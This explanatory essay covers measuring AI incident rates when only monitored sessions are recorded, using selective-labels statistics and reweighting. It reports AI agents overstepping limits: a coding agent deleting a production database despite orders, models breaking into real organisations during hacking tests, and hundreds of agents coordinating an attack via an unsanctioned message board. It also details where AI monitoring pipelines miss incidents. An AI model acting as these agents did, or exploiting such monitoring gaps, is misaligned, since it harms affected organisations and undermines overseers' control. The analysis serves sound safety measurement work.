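# Learning from AI incident reports when only monitored cases are recorded

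## What an incident record shows and what it leaves out

An AI incident is an occasion on which an AI system caused a defined harm, or took an unauthorised action that could have caused one. In July 2025, a coding agent on the software platform Replit reportedly deleted a live production database during a freeze on changes, after being told repeatedly not to change anything. An agent is a program in which a language model plans and carries out steps with tools such as a browser or a command line. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) lists that case among 487 public records of agents going wrong, or of researchers showing that they could. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) gives counts for two broader collections: 1,460 incidents in the AI Incident Database, to which contributors submit mostly news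 articles, and 9,218 in the monitor that the OECD builds from news coverage. AI developers also have internal monitoring data, most of which outsiders never see.

An incident record is good evidence that a kind of failure happens, and often of how it happened. It also sets a minimum for the total, since, as Mengesha and colleagues point out, the true amount of harm cannot be lower than the amount already recorded. This assumes that no incident is counted twice, but the OECD monitor can split one event into several entries when the press returns to it weeks later. The record alone doesn't show how often a failure happens. Calculating how often agents delete databases, for example, requires knowing how many agents had the chance. Kumar and colleagues describe their registry as "not a census of deployed systems or agent runs" and decline to compute failure rates from it.

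Even a proportion calculated entirely from recorded incidents can reflect how the records were collected. In the registry, 184 of the 487 records, or 38%, involve harm to a real party, but that share is not the chance that an agent failure causes harm. Researchers' vulnerability disclosures and demonstrations account for 285 of the records, and only 5 of those involved real harm. The other 202 come from attacks in the wild and from failures without an attacker, and 179 of those involved real harm. If researchers had published twice as many disclosures and demonstrations with the same results, the share would have dropped to about a quarter without any agent behaving better.

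A *session* is one run or conversation of a deployed AI system. A *monitored session* is one that somebody logged and scanned, so an incident in it could have been found. A *recorded incident* is one that somebody flagged, investigated, confirmed and entered in a record. *Coverage* is the share of all sessions that are monitored. People who consult incident records usually want to know about all sessions, but the records only include incidents from monitored ones.

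### The selective labels problem

Researchers who study courts ran into the same difficulty with bail. Before a trial, a judge decides whether the defendant waits at home or in jail, and would like to know whether the defendant would fail to appear if released. Past cases contain that outcome only for people whom some judge chose to release, because a defendant in jail had no opportunity to miss the hearing. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju et al., 2017) describes this difficulty, which is now known by that name. In machine learning, a "label" is the outcome attached to a case, and labels are selective when an earlier decision determined which cases have one.

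This matters because judges release the defendants they expect to come back, rather than a random sample. The failure rate among the released is therefore a poor guide to what would happen if a court released everybody. Matching defendants on their files only partly corrects for this, because the judge has seen more than the file. Suppose two defendants have the same age, charge and criminal history, but one comes to court with an employer who vouches for him. The judge releases him and jails the other. An analyst who has only the files would treat the two as interchangeable and use the first defendant's outcome to predict the second's. Lakkaraju and colleagues call such hidden influences on both the decision and the outcome "unobservables". Their method for getting around them, contraction, relies on some judges being more lenient than others.

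This pattern appears wherever a decision screens cases in or out. Banks never learn whether the applicants they refused would have repaid. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) reports that researchers who tested credit-scoring algorithms on approved applicants systematically misjudged how accurate and fair the algorithms were for all applicants. *Ground(less) Truth* (2023) gives the example of child welfare, where some outcomes, such as placement in foster care, are visible only for cases an agency chose to investigate. The parallel with AI incidents is especially close here because an investigator's choice affects which events enter the data.

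| | Bail | Child welfare | AI deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case | A defendant awaiting trial | A family referred to the agency | A session |
| Decision | The judge releases or detains | The agency investigates or does not | The company monitors and investigates, or does not |
| Outcome | The defendant appears or fails to appear | The child enters foster care or does not | The session contains an incident or does not |
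| Outcome missing for | Detained defendants | Families the agency screened out | Unmonitored sessions, and flagged ones nobody followed up |

### Where the comparison with bail is loose

An AI session enters an incident record only after several decisions by different people: whether to keep a log, whether to run a scanner over it, whether to open the flagged case, whether to confirm it and whether to tell anyone. Cases can drop out at each step, for different reasons. A judge, by contrast, makes one decision on a known date, and a clerk records it. Treating the steps behind an incident record as a single yes-or-no choice called "monitoring" simplifies the arithmetic but gets the details wrong.

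The missing outcomes are also of a different kind. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels*, distinguish labels that exist for everyone but stay hidden from labels that come into being only when the decision is favourable. Bail is mostly a case of the latter. As Liu and colleagues note, someone in detention cannot, by definition, fail to appear, so the question is what *would* have happened. An unmonitored AI session is over, and it either contained an incident or it didn't. This makes the analyst's position somewhat better than the court's. The rate among unmonitored sessions is an ordinary fact about the past, and a company that stored logs without scanning them could go back and find out. (If monitoring itself changes how users or agents behave, the hypothetical question returns: what would the same sessions have been like unwatched?)

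Rare incidents are hard to measure by sampling. A court that releases a few thousand defendants will see many missed hearings, but if two AI sessions in every thousand contain an incident, someone who opens 1,000 unmonitored sessions at random should expect to find only two, and has about one chance in seven of finding none. When incidents are rare, a small hidden group of sessions can also account for a large share of them. If a kind of use makes up 1% of sessions and goes wrong one time in five, while the rest go wrong at a rate of two per thousand, that 1% contributes about as many incidents as all the other sessions combined.

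The most awkward problem is that nobody may have a list of the sessions, whereas a court has a list of its defendants. The developer of a hosted product can count sessions. For a model that people download and run on their own machines, there may be no count, and then the share of sessions that were monitored is unknown. Mengesha and colleagues remark that for most kinds of AI harm we rarely know how many people use a system or how many conversations take place. *Scheming in the wild* (2026), which collects incidents of apparent AI scheming from posts on the social network X, reports that the true rate is almost certainly higher than the posts suggest, but that how much higher cannot be determined without developers' internal monitoring data. Even those data would cover only the sessions that the developer monitored.

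The works on bail and lending show that selective labels distort real evaluations in those fields, but they don't test this on AI incident logs, so applying their findings to AI rests on argument. Researchers have begun to propose using the same statistical tools for AI. *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (2026), for example, suggests analyzing AI incident databases with a method that the economist Charles Manski developed for missing outcomes. The core of the problem is arithmetic, though, so it can be shown without a field trial.

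### The part of the rate that nobody observed

Any overall incident rate is a weighted average of two rates:

overall rate = coverage × monitored rate + (1 − coverage) × unmonitored rate

This is the law of total probability, and it holds whatever the reasons for monitoring were. *Estimating the COVID-19 Infection Rate* (Manski and Molinari, 2020) uses the same step, splitting a population into people who had been tested and people who had not. By 6 April 2020, about 0.5% of the population of Illinois, 1.7% of New York's and 1.2% of Italy's had been tested. Without some assumption about the untested, the infection rate in each place could have been anywhere in a range more than 98 percentage points wide. The paper concludes that the test results revealed "almost nothing about the population infection rate". Infection testing is a closer model for AI incidents than bail is, because an untested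 person is either infected or not, just as an unmonitored session either contained an incident or did not.

Suppose a company's AI agents run 1,000,000 sessions. In some they write and run code, and in the others they act on websites through a browser. The company monitors 600,000 sessions and finds 1,200 incidents. Assume for now that monitoring detects every incident in the sessions it covers and does not affect what happens in them.

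| Kind of session | Monitored sessions | Incidents found | Incidents per 1,000 monitored sessions | Unmonitored sessions | Incidents in unmonitored sessions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 500,000 | 500 | 1.0 | 100,000 | Unknown |
| Browsing | 100,000 | 700 | 7.0 | 300,000 | Unknown |
| All | 600,000 | 1,200 | 2.0 | 400,000 | Unknown |

Coverage is 0.6 and the monitored rate is 2.0 incidents per 1,000 sessions. If *r* is the unmonitored rate, also per 1,000, the overall rate is 0.6 × 2.0 + 0.4 × *r*, or 1.2 + 0.4*r*. The company knows the 1.2, but the table's counts of monitored sessions and incidents give no information about *r*. If *r* is 2.0, the overall rate is also 2.0. If *r* is 10, meaning that one unmonitored session in a hundred went wrong, the overall rate is 5.2, which is 2.6 times the published figure.

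The usual margin of error doesn't protect against this problem, because it measures only how much chance could have changed the count among sessions of the sort the company monitors. With 1,200 incidents in 600,000 sessions, a standard 95% confidence interval for the monitored rate is roughly 1.9 to 2.1 per 1,000. Monitoring another 600,000 sessions picked in the same way would narrow that interval, but if the total number of sessions grew in proportion, the uncertainty about *r* would be unchanged.

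An analyst can also assume a value for *r* without noticing. Dividing the 1,200 incidents by all 1,000,000 sessions gives 1.2 per 1,000, which is correct only if *r* is zero, meaning that none of the 400,000 unmonitored sessions contained an incident. *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) describes a version of this error in medical data, where only some patients took a laboratory test and the rest count as healthy by default. In the notation of *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026), *Y\** is 1 if a session contained an incident and 0 if not, and *Z* is 1 if somebody monitored it and 0 if not. The recorded outcome is the product, *Y* = *ZY\**, so *Y* is 0 for every unmonitored session, whether or not it contained an incident. In a spreadsheet that keeps *Y* and drops *Z*, a monitored session with no incident looks the same as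 an unmonitored session.

The direction of the error also varies. In early 2020 people commonly needed symptoms or contact with a known case to get a test, so the infection rate was presumably higher among the tested than among the rest. Judges select in the opposite direction, releasing the people they consider safe. A company that monitors its riskiest products is like the health service, and its monitored rate probably overstates the overall one. A company that can monitor only customers who agreed to logging may be like the court, with a monitored rate that is too low, if the customers who refuse also give agents the most dangerous permissions. Without knowing which of these a company resembles, we cannot tell whether 2.0 is too high or too low.

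### Why the outcomes are missing

Reasonable assumptions about *r* depend on why the 400,000 sessions went unmonitored. Statisticians distinguish three situations, whose names are easy to misread.

Outcomes are *missing completely at random* when the reason they are missing is unrelated to anything about the case. This would be true if a company's software gave every session, whatever its type, the same 60% chance of being logged. Monitored and unmonitored sessions would then differ only by chance, and 2.0 per 1,000 would be a fair estimate for both. The invented company instead monitored 83% of its coding sessions and 25% of its browsing sessions, a gap that chance could not produce with this many sessions.

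Outcomes are *missing at random*, without the "completely", when monitored and unmonitored sessions with the same recorded features have the same incident rate. This can be true even when monitoring follows a pattern. Suppose the company built its logging tools for the coding product and has connected only a quarter of the browsing servers so far, and the system assigns browsing sessions to servers regardless of what the user wants done. Browsing is then under-represented in the log, but the logged browsing sessions are typical of browsing. The overall rate of 2.0 is misleading, because browsing makes up one in six monitored sessions but three in four unmonitored ones. The separate rates, 1.0 for coding and 7.0 for browsing, can still be trusted.

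Outcomes are *missing not at random* when monitored and unmonitored sessions have different incident rates even though their recorded features are the same. Suppose the company lets customers switch logging off, and those who do tend to be the ones whose agents log in to bank accounts and payment systems. The record has a field for "browsing" but none for "has access to money". Unmonitored browsing sessions would then be more dangerous than monitored ones, and the figure of 7.0 would be too low for them by an amount that can't be calculated from the table. The customer, like the judge, knows something relevant that the record omits.

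*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* makes the same distinction for decision-making algorithms. When outcomes are missing at random given the recorded features, and every kind of case has some chance of selection, its methods give a single estimate. When the person deciding knew more than the record contains, it offers only partial results, for particular ways of counting errors. The company can use the 83% and the 25% in its table to rule out the lottery. It cannot use the table to distinguish the half-finished roll-out from the customers with something to protect, because both would produce identical numbers in every column the company can fill in. To tell them apart, it would need to know how the logging came to cover the sessions it covers.

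## State the claim and trace how a case enters the record

How much an analyst needs to know about the missing cases depends on what she wants to conclude. A claim like "AI agents break into other people's systems" is too vague to test against incident data. She has to specify which AI systems, sessions, harm and period the claim covers. She also has to specify whether she is claiming that the harm can happen, that it happens at a certain rate, that the rate is changing, or that the rate is higher in one place than in another.

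Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, disclosed in July 2026 that its models had broken into the systems of real organisations in three incidents during tests of their hacking ability. The office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US House of Representatives, asked in a follow-up letter which period, models and types of evaluation the 141,006 runs Anthropic had reviewed covered, and whether these three incidents were the only ones. Three in 141,006 is about 2 per 100,000, but without answers to those questions it is unclear what this is a rate of. If only a tenth of the runs had a working route to the internet, those runs would be the *exposure*, the occasions on which a break-in could have happened, and the rate among them would be ten times higher.

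The figure wouldn't apply to Anthropic's customers either. Anthropic says the models in these evaluations had been through safety training but ran without the monitoring and the classifiers (programs that flag text suggesting misuse) that it adds when it releases a model generally. One of the three was an internal research model.

### What each kind of claim needs

One confirmed incident shows that a failure can happen, however many other cases went unrecorded. The remaining doubt is about the case itself, since investigators may have misread the log, or a person may have typed the command instead of the agent. Showing that a failure doesn't happen is much harder. An empty record is evidence of that only to the extent that an incident would have been recorded if it had happened.

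A rate needs a count of sessions and an estimate of how many incidents went missing on the way. If every entry is genuine and nobody has counted an incident twice, then

recorded incidents ÷ all sessions = true incident rate × share of incidents that reach the record

The left side can be small because incidents are rare or because few of them are recorded, and we can't tell which from the formula alone.

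Trends are a little easier to estimate. Dividing this year's recorded rate by last year's cancels the unknown share of incidents that reach the record, provided that share stayed the same. An analyst then doesn't need to know whether it is one in five or one in fifty. But a constant share is a lot to assume about AI companies at the moment. For instance, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* reports that the company has expanded its offline monitoring, which checks sessions after the fact, to most other internal use of its frontier agents. Recorded incidents could rise after such a change even if the agents behaved as before.

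Recorded incidents are a fair basis for comparing companies or products only if the same share of incidents is recorded for each. A company that monitors nearly everything can record more incidents than a careless competitor, and a ranking based on those records would then make the careless company look safer.

### One incident or seven hundred

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cyber evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026), by METR, an organisation that tests AI models, found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents joined the attack. This would be one incident in a record that counts attacks, but about 700 in a record that counts sessions, if each agent's run is a session.

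Both counts are legitimate, but the larger one is easy to misinterpret. Seven hundred of 1,200 agents is 58%, and the textbook formula gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 56% to 61%. That formula assumes that each agent behaved independently. METR found that the agents, which were supposed to be isolated, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned board. Once some agents had started, the 1,200 could no longer be treated as separate trials. The share that joins an attack in the next evaluation could be zero or nearly all, and one episode is not enough to measure how much that share varies between episodes.

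The same problem can affect ordinary monitoring data. The invented company in the previous section found 1,200 incidents in 600,000 monitored sessions, with an interval of about 1.9 to 2.1 per 1,000. Suppose the incidents came in 120 unrelated outbreaks of ten sessions each, perhaps because a faulty update reached ten customers at a time. There are then only 120 independent events, and the interval widens to about 1.6 to 2.4. If incidents come in independent outbreaks of *m* sessions, the margin of error grows by a factor of √*m*. And if 700 of the 1,200 incidents belonged to one outbreak, the company's rate would have been 0.8 per 1,000 in a period without it.

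Both counts are therefore worth keeping. The number of separate events better indicates how often trouble starts, while the number of sessions better indicates how far it spreads. Each needs its own denominator, with attacks divided by evaluations and participating agents divided by agent runs. Dividing 700 agents by the number of evaluations would not produce a useful figure.

### Six gates between an incident and the record

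An incident usually has to pass six gates before it appears in a record: logging, scanning, flagging, investigation, confirmation and reporting.

The decision about logging is normally made before the session starts, by someone who doesn't know what will happen in it. That may be an engineer setting up a product, a customer whose contract forbids storing data, or an employee who runs an agent outside the usual tools. Because each decision applies to a whole kind of use, records tend to be missing for whole groups of sessions. rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blog's commentary, describes an Anthropic employee whose AI use the company did not log. The employee's agent started other agents, one of which deleted a large number of computing jobs. The company learned of the incident from the deletion. It believes the agent meant to remove only its own jobs, but it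 has no monitoring record to check this against. The company might not have noticed if the agent had quietly copied a file instead.

In **scanning**, a safety team decides which logs a monitor will read, usually based on the type of traffic and the cost of reading it. According to rud.is, Anthropic's monitors read all of one kind of internal agent traffic and well under one per cent of some others. An analyst can still scale up from a lightly scanned category if software picked the sessions within it by chance. But a team that scans lightly where it expects little trouble will find little there. A monitor that reads requests one at a time can also miss harm spread over many of them. According to rud.is, this is one reason Anthropic plans to keep data from its most capable models for 30 days.

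Software does most of the **flagging**, and engineers set the threshold. The monitor has only the text of the session, and it is better at finding failures that resemble those its designers anticipated. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) includes a plan from October 2024 under which a simple, cheap model could scan content first and a stronger model would examine whatever looked suspicious, with human reviewers for edge cases. This saves money, but the stronger model can't catch incidents the cheaper one missed. If the cheap model catches 60% of incidents and the strong one recognises 95% of those, both models together flag 57% of all incidents. A perfect second model would raise that only to 60%.

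The choice of detector also affects which incidents are counted most often. Anthropic's *Transparency Hub* lists 15,079 child-safety reports to NCMEC, the US centre that collects them, for the first half of 2026. Matching uploads against digital fingerprints of known abuse material produced 12,614 of these, while a classifier for material not previously identified produced 2,018. The large share of known material may reflect how easily software recognises a known file as much as what people upload.

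At the **investigation** gate, people choose which flagged cases to open, using the monitor's severity score and any other information they can see quickly. Cases that look mild wait, and some are never opened. OpenAI said in March 2026 that it sends the more severe cases from its internal monitoring to human reviewers within 30 minutes. At Anthropic, according to rud.is, a second stage of software removes false alarms and leaves a few dozen cases a week for researchers to read. Limited staff can hide a trend completely, because a team that can open 50 cases a week will still open 50 after the number of incidents doubles.

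**Confirmation** means deciding whether the case fits the definition of an incident. The reviewer has the log, if there is one, and perhaps the customer's version of events. Ambiguous cases drop out at this step, especially if the definition depends on what the system was trying to do. Reviewers can also confirm a case that wasn't an incident. Decisions to ban users give some idea of how companies correct such errors. An earlier edition of Anthropic's *Transparency Hub* lists about 52,000 appeals against account bans in the second half of 2025 and about 1,700 bans overturned. The ratio, about 3%, isn't the error rate, since many users who were wrongly banned may not have appealed. The figures also don't measure how often genuine misuse was dismissed as harmless, because those users have no reason to appeal.

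**Reporting** is a decision for managers, lawyers and communications staff, who know what the law requires them to disclose and how the case would look in a newspaper. They tend to leave out routine cases and those that would reveal a weakness to attackers. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report September 2026* (2026), for example, presents misuse cases chosen for being notable or new rather than typical. Informative cases can also be left out. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that Anthropic had one of its own models review a draft of its August risk report. The model objected that the company had fully redacted an incident that was among the most informative about how well its models were aligned. Public databases then apply their own filters. For example, the OECD monitor's entry *Anthropic Raises AI Misalignment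 and Cybersecurity Risk in Latest Model Report* (2026) is built from press coverage of that same risk report.

Some cases enter the record without being flagged by the monitor. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in February, lists informal noticing by staff, checks on proposed code changes, security monitoring and outside reports alongside offline monitoring. The Next Web reports that in April 2026 an outside tip led the company to contractors who had exploited a flaw to use models beyond their assigned work. These other channels can catch what the monitor missed, but they favour incidents that somebody outside the system can see.

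### How few incidents may survive

The share of incidents that reaches the record is the product of the pass rates at the gates, with each rate measured among the incidents that passed the previous gate. The invented figures below follow 1,000 incidents of an obvious kind, such as deleted databases, and 1,000 of a quiet kind, such as agents reading files they had no permission to open. The figures leave out side doors.

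| Gate | Obvious: pass rate | Obvious: remaining | Quiet: pass rate | Quiet: remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logging | 80% | 800 | 80% | 800 |
| Scanning | 75% | 600 | 75% | 600 |
| Flagging | 90% | 540 | 20% | 120 |
| Investigation | 80% | 432 | 30% | 36 |
| Confirmation | 75% | 324 | 75% | 27 |
| Reporting | 50% | 162 | 10% | about 3 |

None of these pass rates is absurd on its own, yet only about 165 of the 2,000 incidents reach the record. The record would contain about 60 deleted databases for every case of unauthorised reading, although the two were equally common. A reader who assumed the record showed how common each type of incident was would put nearly all their effort into protecting databases.

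In the table, logging and scanning together let through 60% of both obvious and quiet incidents, the same as the invented company's coverage. Most of the difference between the two kinds arises later, inside the monitored sessions, so even 100% coverage would leave only about 4 or 5 quiet incidents out of 1,000 in the record.

If the company then doubled its investigators and opened 60% of the flagged quiet cases instead of 30%, the number of quiet incidents in the record would double too. An analyst who didn't know about the hiring could easily report that agents were getting worse.

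### Two gaps at AI companies

In March 2026, OpenAI reported in *How we monitor internal coding agents for misalignment* that it monitored 99.9% of its internal coding traffic, and that the remainder, under 0.1%, came primarily from bespoke or local setups. The unmonitored traffic is unlikely to be a random sample, because it has a technical cause in common. People who build their own setups may be doing unusual work, perhaps with unusual permissions, or they may simply prefer their own tools, and we can't tell which from OpenAI's figure.

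Whether such a small gap matters depends on the claim. Suppose 10,000 of 10 million sessions were unmonitored, and a fairly common failure occurred in 2 of every 1,000 monitored sessions. Even at ten times that rate, the unmonitored sessions would add only 200 incidents to nearly 20,000, so the overall rate would barely change. A rare failure, such as deliberate sabotage, might occur only once in a million monitored sessions, or about ten times in total. If it occurred once in a thousand unmonitored sessions, there would be another ten cases, so about half of all the sabotage would occur in the 0.1% of sessions that were unmonitored.

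A single unmonitored session could make a claim of absence false. OpenAI also said that it had not yet detected any real-world examples of sabotage or scheming. That finding covers only monitored traffic and depends on the monitor's detection rate, and OpenAI's comparison with employees' own reports is only a limited check on that rate. The 99.9% is also a share of traffic, and one long agent run can produce as much traffic as many short ones, so the share of sessions could be higher or lower. Neither the finding nor the figure covers customers' use.

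The gap that Anthropic disclosed in August 2026 was much larger in absolute terms. According to The Next Web, the classifiers meant to block help with biological weapons were not in force from May 2025 to April 2026 on the platforms where contractors give feedback on the company's models. Roughly 50,000 people produced about 133 million exchanges there. A setting intended only for internal use had switched off both the blocking and the logging of flags, so flagged traffic, in the company's words, "was not recorded or propagated to any review mechanisms".

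These exchanges came from people whom outside vendors had vetted, often poorly, and most of those people could hold open-ended conversations with the models. The same setting removed both a safeguard and the evidence of what happened without it, so the record was blank where misuse would have been easiest. Anthropic thought that before April 2026 a malicious person could probably have got a job with one of the vendors. Anyone who knew about the gap would have had a reason to seek it out, in which case the average contractor's behavior would be a poor guide to the worst contractor's. The raw transcripts survived, however, and Anthropic found no clearly concerning misuse when it later searched them.

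The more general problem is that Anthropic didn't know there was a gap to measure. It now says its February risk report "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface". If a whole group of sessions is left out of the denominator, measured coverage can be close to 100% while millions of exchanges go unmonitored. There is no evidence that this affects OpenAI's 99.9%, but the accuracy of any such figure depends on a complete list of uses. Anthropic concluded that other, similar issues unknown to it had become more likely.

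### Watching the accounts with the most incidents

A sensible-looking policy can also create gaps. A company that can watch only some customers closely might pick those with the most past incidents. Liu (2026), in *High-Coverage Blind Spots in Online Abuse Monitoring*, tested a similar rule on abusive replies to social-media accounts. The data covered 384 accounts and 945,987 replies, of which 19,152 were flagged as abusive. The 25 accounts with the most flagged replies accounted for 75.56% of all flagged replies. Liu then picked 25 accounts by the *proportion* of their replies that were flagged, adjusted so that a handful of replies wouldn't decide a small account's rank. These accounted for only 5.04% of flagged replies, but 7.13% of the replies they received were flagged, compared with 2.27% for the first list. Only one account was on both lists.

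A small account can have a high proportion of flagged replies by luck. To check for this, Liu repeatedly split each account's replies into two random halves, chose accounts using one half and measured them on the other, keeping the mix of account types the same on both lists. The accounts chosen by proportion still had a flagging rate of 4.98%, against 2.69% for those chosen by count. In simulations where all accounts of the same type had the same underlying rate, the two lists still barely overlapped, but the accounts chosen by proportion no longer had the higher rate. The small overlap therefore proves little by itself, but the difference in rates on fresh replies is evidence that some accounts really did fare worse. Attacks on people's identity also made up 18.01% of flagged replies on the list chosen by proportion, compared with 1.94% on the list chosen by count.

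How much this matters again depends on the claim. We can calculate from Liu's figures that the 25 accounts with the most flagged replies received about two thirds of all replies, and that the flagging rate among the other 359 accounts was about 1.5%. Someone who watched only those 25 would have estimated an overall rate of 2.27% when the true figure was 2.02%, which is a small error. But they would not have known that some small accounts were receiving abuse at three times that rate.

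The result was weaker in a second dataset, of replies to candidates in a UK election. The two lists shared eight of their 25 accounts. When Liu chose accounts using earlier replies and measured them on later ones, with party and gender balanced, the accounts chosen by proportion did not have the higher rate at any of the three cut-off dates. The study shows that a list can capture most known cases and still miss the accounts with the highest rates, though its numbers come from replies and don't apply to AI sessions. Liu could see this only because the data included replies to the accounts each list left out, and a company has no such data for customers it never monitored.

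### A checklist for drawing the gates

1. Write the claim in one sentence, naming the systems, the sessions, the harm and the period, and whether it concerns existence, a rate, a trend or a comparison.
2. Choose the unit of count, use it in both numerator and denominator, and mark entries that share a cause.
3. List every way people use the system, including staff, contractors, testers and anyone running a copy elsewhere. Build the list from contracts, accounts and access keys, since a monitoring dashboard shows only what somebody connected to it.
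4. For each of the six gates, note who decides, what they know at the time, and when the rule last changed.
5. Put a pass rate beside each gate, separately for obvious and quiet incidents, and write "unknown" where nobody has measured it.
6. Add the side doors, such as tips and complaints, and note which entries came through them.
7. For each group of sessions that drops out, ask what its members have in common and whether that could make the harm more or less likely.

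## Reweight monitored cases to resemble unmonitored ones

The invented company monitors too much coding and too little browsing. Browsing makes up 40% of its sessions but only a sixth of the monitored ones, and it goes wrong seven times as often as coding. If that imbalance is the only thing wrong with the sample, the company can correct it by counting each monitored browsing session several times, to represent unmonitored browsing sessions as well, and each monitored coding session only slightly more than once.

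Statisticians call this inverse-probability weighting. *Selection Bias Correction in Retail Intelligence* (2026) traces it to Horvitz and Thompson's 1952 work on survey sampling and to Rosenbaum and Rubin, who introduced the propensity score in 1983. Here the propensity score is the *monitoring probability*, the chance that the company monitors a session with given recorded features.

### From features to weights

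The analyst first needs the same features for every session, monitored or not. Nobody has read the unmonitored sessions, so the features must come from billing records, account settings and server data. They must also describe the session as it was before anyone decided whether to monitor it. The analyst can use "browsing" as a feature but not "triggered a warning", because an unscanned session can't trigger one.

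Next she estimates the monitoring probabilities. With two kinds of session, she can divide the number monitored by the total, which gives 500,000 / 600,000 = 0.83 for coding and 100,000 / 400,000 = 0.25 for browsing. With many features she would fit a model. *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) uses such a model for survey replies. The survey team knew the field, publication and citation rates, academic age and earlier AI use of everyone they had contacted, including the people who never replied. They used logistic regression, a standard model for yes-or-no events, to estimate each person's chance of replying, and fitted it separately in each field because the reasons for replying might differ between fields.

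The weight is one divided by the probability, which makes 1.2 for coding and 4 for browsing.

| Kind of session | All sessions | Monitoring probability | Weight | Incidents found | Weighted incidents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 600,000 | 0.83 | 1.2 | 500 | 600 |
| Browsing | 400,000 | 0.25 | 4 | 700 | 2,800 |
| All | 1,000,000 | | | 1,200 | 3,400 |

The estimate is 3,400 incidents in a million sessions, or 3.4 per 1,000. The company found 1,200 of them, which leaves 2,200 in the 400,000 unmonitored sessions. That is a rate of 5.5 per 1,000, compared with 2.0 in the company's record.

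In general, let *N* be the number of all sessions, *Y*, as before, the recorded outcome (1 for a recorded incident and 0 otherwise) and *e*(*X*) the monitoring probability of a session with features *X*. Then

estimated overall rate = (1/*N*) × sum over all sessions of *Y* ÷ *e*(*X*)

Reweighting works because a browsing session has a one in four chance of being included in the sum and counts four times when it is, so on average it counts once.

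Stratification reaches the same number by a route that is easier to explain. The analyst takes the incident rate in each group and averages the rates by the groups' shares of *all* sessions:

estimated overall rate = sum over groups of (group's share of all sessions) × (incident rate among the group's monitored sessions)

For the company this is 0.6 × 1.0 + 0.4 × 7.0 = 3.4. The two formulas agree exactly when the monitoring probability in each group is the observed share. They can differ when a model supplies the probabilities. *Selection Bias Correction in Retail Intelligence* cites work that found stratification often removes about as much bias and is less affected when the model is wrong.

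Before trusting the result, the analyst should check that the weighted monitored sessions resemble the whole population. The shares of coding and browsing sessions match automatically because she built the weights from them, so checking a feature she left out is more informative. If 30% of all sessions run at night but only 12% of the weighted monitored sessions do, she needs to include time of day in the weights.

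She should also check the weights. A weight of 5,000 means one session represents 5,000. Weights that are all close to 1 can be a bad sign too. *PUe* (2026), a paper on partly labelled data, warns that estimated probabilities can degenerate towards 1 for labelled cases and 0 for unlabelled ones. An analyst could cause this by using the log file's storage location as a feature. The model would then predict monitoring almost perfectly, every monitored session would get a weight of about 1, and her weighted count would be about the same 1,200 incidents she started with.

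### Predicting incidents instead

Another approach, outcome modelling, does not use the monitoring probabilities. The analyst uses the monitored sessions to predict how often each kind of session goes wrong, then applies the predictions to every session and adds them up. With two groups, this is the same as stratification. With many features, it requires a model of what makes incidents likely, whereas weighting requires a model of what makes monitoring likely.

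A *doubly robust* estimator uses both models. It starts from the predicted incidents for all sessions and then corrects them using the errors the predictions made in monitored sessions, weighted by inverse probability. If *m*(*X*) is the predicted rate, the estimate is

(1/*N*) × [sum over all sessions of *m*(*X*) + sum over monitored sessions of (*Y* − *m*(*X*)) ÷ *e*(*X*)]

Suppose the analyst's outcome model is useless and predicts 2.0 incidents per 1,000 sessions of every kind. It predicts 2,000 incidents in total. Among monitored coding sessions, it predicts 1,000 incidents and the company found 500, an error of −500, which becomes −600 at a weight of 1.2. Among monitored browsing sessions, it predicts 200 and the company found 700, an error of +500, which becomes +2,000 at a weight of 4. The corrected total is 2,000 − 600 + 2,000 = 3,400, the same as before.

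The estimate is also correct if the predictions are right (1.0 and 7.0) but the analyst wrongly gives every session the same weight. The predictions add up to 3,400, and the bad weights don't change that total because there are no prediction errors to multiply. If both models are wrong in these ways, the total is 2,000 and her estimate equals the recorded rate of 2.0.

The name "doubly robust" can give too much confidence. Both models usually use the same features, so one missing feature can make both wrong. *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* also points out that weighting and its doubly robust variants need *overlap*, meaning that every kind of session has some chance of being monitored. They also need outcomes to be missing at random, given the recorded features. All three estimators depend on both conditions.

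### Verification bias in medicine

Medical researchers have used these corrections for decades. They often want to know how well a cheap test detects a disease, but only an expensive or invasive procedure can establish who has it, and doctors mostly send patients with a positive test for the procedure. The resulting error is called verification bias, and Begg and Greenes published the standard correction in 1983. *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* reports that Begg and Greenes reviewed 145 studies from 1976 to 1980 and found that 26% had the bias without the investigators recognising it. A later review of 112 studies in major journals found it in 54%.

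*Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* (Cronin and Vickers, 2008) gives an invented example in which doctors scan 500 patients for cancer. The scan looks abnormal in 100 patients, and 75 of them have a biopsy, which finds cancer in 50. Of the 400 patients with a normal scan, 40 have a biopsy, which finds cancer in 5. Among patients who had a biopsy, the scan caught 50 of 55 cancers, so its sensitivity (the share of real cases it detects) appears to be 91%.

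The Begg and Greenes correction applies the cancer rates among biopsied patients to everyone with the same scan result. Two thirds of the 100 abnormal scans gives about 67 cancers, and one eighth of the 400 normal scans gives 50. The scan therefore caught 67 of 117 cancers, which lowers its estimated sensitivity to 57%. The correction raises specificity, the share of healthy patients whom the scan correctly clears, from 58% to 91%. This method stratifies patients by scan result. Weighting biopsied patients by 100/75 if their scan was abnormal and by 400/40 if it was normal gives the same figures.

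An AI company can use the same calculation to estimate its monitor's detection rate, with the monitor's flag in place of the scan and a full investigation in place of the biopsy. Without this correction, a company that investigates most flagged sessions but only a few unflagged ones will overestimate how much its monitor catches. If it never investigates unflagged sessions, it has no data for the unflagged group, and the monitor appears to catch everything.

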